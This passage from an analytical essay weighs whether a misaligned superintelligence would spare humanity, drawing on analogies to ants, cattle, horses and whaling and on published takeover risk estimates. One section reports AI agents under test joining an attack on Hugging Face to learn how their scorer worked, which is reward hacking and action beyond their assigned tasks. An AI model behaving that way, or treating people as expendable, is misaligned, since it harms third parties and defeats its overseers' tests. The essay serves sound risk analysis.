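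*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) concludes that even misaligned, greedy AIs that are stronger than people would have reason to take only some of what people make. If people can move between rival AIs, an AI that takes everything will drive them away and lose its future income. If people can't leave, they can threaten to produce only enough to live on, and a patient AI will pay them in advance to produce more.

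That AI resembles Colin Clark's imaginary whale owner, who keeps a herd only while it is a good investment. The economic argument holds only while people make something that the AI wants and can't produce more efficiently itself with their land and energy.

### Trading with ants, cows and horses

When somebody suggests that an advanced AI might trade with people, a common answer is that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues in *We don’t trade with ants* that this answer misunderstands why people don't. Ants could do many useful jobs, such as clearing debris from pipes, cleaning the outsides of skyscrapers and keeping other insects off crops. She roughly estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day and could sweep the floor of a small cafeteria for $5.

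People can't make such a deal with ants because they can't explain it to them. She points out that even a very simple understanding would help both sides. If people could tell ants that leaving the house would get them a plate of honey in the garden, nobody would need to poison them. AIs will be able to talk to people, so the main obstacle to trading with ants won't apply to trade between AIs and people.

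Grace concedes that the comparison is less comforting in one respect, since ants can do things that people can't, whereas AIs may eventually do everything that people can. She doubts only that this will happen as soon as AIs become powerful, so her argument is strongest for a transitional period. Communication would still matter after that, because a person who understands a warning can get out of the way.

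Cattle are the best example of an animal that people keep in enormous numbers because it is useful. Soares answers that people keep cows because they don't yet know how to turn the same materials into something they would like better. If companies learn to grow good beef cheaply in tanks, the number of cows may fall steeply. He expects that a superintelligence would similarly learn to make better trading partners out of people's atoms, and would then take people apart to do it.

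The horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak in about 1910 as cars and tractors replaced horses, according to *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* in the book's supplement. A few horses were still useful, and people kept others because they were fond of them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a fall of that size in the human population would be the worst event in history, and they don't expect people to stay useful to a superintelligence.

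Trading with a weaker partner is better than leaving it alone, as economists might object, because each side can specialise in what it does comparatively well. But this doesn't show that trade is better than taking the partner's land. A farmer who bought a tractor could have found some job for the old horse, but keeping the horse took hay and a field that the farmer could use for something else.

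People can also preserve a useful animal only in an altered form. They kept domestic cattle, but the wild aurochs from which cattle were bred died out. An AI with a use for people might similarly keep only the kind that suited it, which might not be a kind that people today would want to become.

### Side effects that an AI would foresee

Many of the people who drove animals to extinction didn't realize they were doing it. A superintelligence would be very unlikely to overlook that people need sunlight. It would also be better than those people were at finding harmless ways to achieve its goals.

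This is a good reason not to treat every accidental extinction as a model for what an AI would do, but it only rules out cases in which people would have acted differently if they had known the danger. Others, such as the vaquita, are still relevant, because Mexico's government knew the danger when it shrank its gillnet ban in 2026.

Foresight makes a difference only to someone who would rather avoid the harm. An AI that gave people no weight could predict their deaths exactly and carry on. If it gave them even a little weight, foresight would be very valuable, because the AI could look for a way to spare them in time.

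### Whether slight concern would be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who has argued with Soares about this at length, thinks a superintelligence might well have that much concern. People care a little about the wishes of creatures that have no power over them, and he estimates that together they would spend much more than a millionth of their resources on protecting such creatures. An AI would have to be far less kind than people are to kill everyone for such a small gain.

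Christiano gives several reasons to think a superintelligence might not be indifferent to people. Humans are the only highly intelligent species we can observe, and they turned out slightly kind even though evolution was not aimed at producing kindness. Companies train AIs on human writing and reward them for treating people well. An AI is also likely to have many goals, and only one of them would have to include some concern for people. In 2023 he still put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11%.

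Yudkowsky has replied that we shouldn't expect an AI to spare people just because doing so would take few resources. A man with $170 billion doesn't give a stranger $77, although that is the same share of his fortune as Earth's sunlight is of the sun's output. But an AI that took Earth's sunlight would be doing something closer to killing a stranger for $77, which few billionaires would do. They refrain because of conscience or the law, so the comparison depends on whether an AI would have anything like a conscience.

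The better reply, made in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, is that an AI's concern for people has to be of just the right kind, and that most kinds would turn out badly. An AI might grant everyone's wishes without safeguards, until somebody wished for the end of the world. It might preserve people only after changing them to suit its preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares note that even keen conservationists might want to change mosquitoes and parasites if they could.

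In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer imagines people who have somehow acquired a desire to protect ants. They get great satisfaction from spearing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside ant colonies to be killed. Some ants die when a spear misses. The ants can't forbid the farms because they can't conceive of them.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as survival. An AI that cared about people imperfectly would be much more likely to keep them alive than to make them happy. Cattle and meat chickens are not threatened with extinction, but many of them lead miserable lives. Greenblatt counts some drastic alterations as equivalent to death, so his estimate of extinction includes some futures in which an AI keeps something that looks human.

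His Redwood Research notes also estimate the price of sparing people. Keeping them alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, at a cost of well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He puts the chance that the AIs have at least slight concern at about 85%, and the chance that this isn't enough at about 20%. Slight concern would therefore exist and be sufficient with a probability of

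$$0.85 \times (1 - 0.20) = 68\%$$

Greenblatt then allows for stronger concern and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people, including the 15% chance that it kills everyone.

Two of his reasons why slight concern for people might not save them have close parallels in whaling. The first is impatience. If a month's delay matters enormously to an AI, it has a lot to lose by sparing people, just as a whaling owner with a high discount rate has a lot to lose by waiting for whales to breed. The second is competition. An AI that slowed down for people's sake might lose out to rivals that didn't, like a whaling crew that spared a whale only for the next ship to kill it. He adds that large organisations are usually bad at acting on tiny priorities, even when doing so would take little effort.

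The history of conservation gives Christiano some support. Cheap precautions have spared albatrosses around South Georgia, while the vaquita, which would cost fishermen more to protect, has fared much worse. Sparing people would take very little of a superintelligence's resources, so slight concern of roughly the right kind would probably be enough, unless the AI was in a great hurry or a race. These cases don't show whether it would have that concern. Anyone who is nearly certain that a takeover would lead to human extinction has to be nearly certain that the AI would lack it, and the evidence doesn't justify that much confidence.

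### What one break-in suggests

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the evaluation organisation METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks. The harm was deliberate, but its purpose had nothing to do with hating the victim. The incident is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because nobody died, the agents were not superintelligent, and the investigators relied heavily on AI tools that they call "often-unreliable" to read the transcripts.

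### What carries over from animals to people

Some lessons from animal extinctions depend only on how the killing works, so they should apply to people too. A large population doesn't protect a species if the killer changes something every member needs, as farmers probably did to the Rocky Mountain locust. Becoming rare doesn't help either if the killer isn't looking for its victims. If an AI took so much of the sun's energy that the Earth began to freeze, the last few thousand people would be no safer than the billions before them, because the AI would still gain as much from the sun.

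The percentages don't apply to a superintelligence, because they reflect human habits, such as farming and carrying rats to islands, and a superintelligence would have different needs and methods. Multiplying the share of extinctions caused by hostility by the chance of an AI takeover therefore doesn't give the chance that an AI will kill people out of hostility.

People caused all of the hundreds of extinctions recorded since 1500, so these cases provide a great deal of evidence about people but very little about powerful minds in general. This is a problem for both sides of the debate. A pessimist who thinks human kindness is a peculiarity of our evolution can't also assume that human carelessness is typical of anything intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that their argument rests on what an AI would gain, and that the animals are only illustrations. In that case, the extinction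 record supports the weaker claim that a powerful mind can kill out of indifference, but the stronger claim that a superintelligence would do so needs other support.

Unlike the animals they have killed, people can understand a threat, organise against it and bargain with whoever is making it. These abilities give people ways to survive, but they also give an AI a reason to regard them as dangerous, which sea cows never gave the people who hunted them.

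Conitzer calls the comparison with ants "very much broken" because people create AI, which is much the same reason Carlsmith gives about chimpanzees. People can try to shape an AI's goals before it becomes powerful, or decide not to build it.
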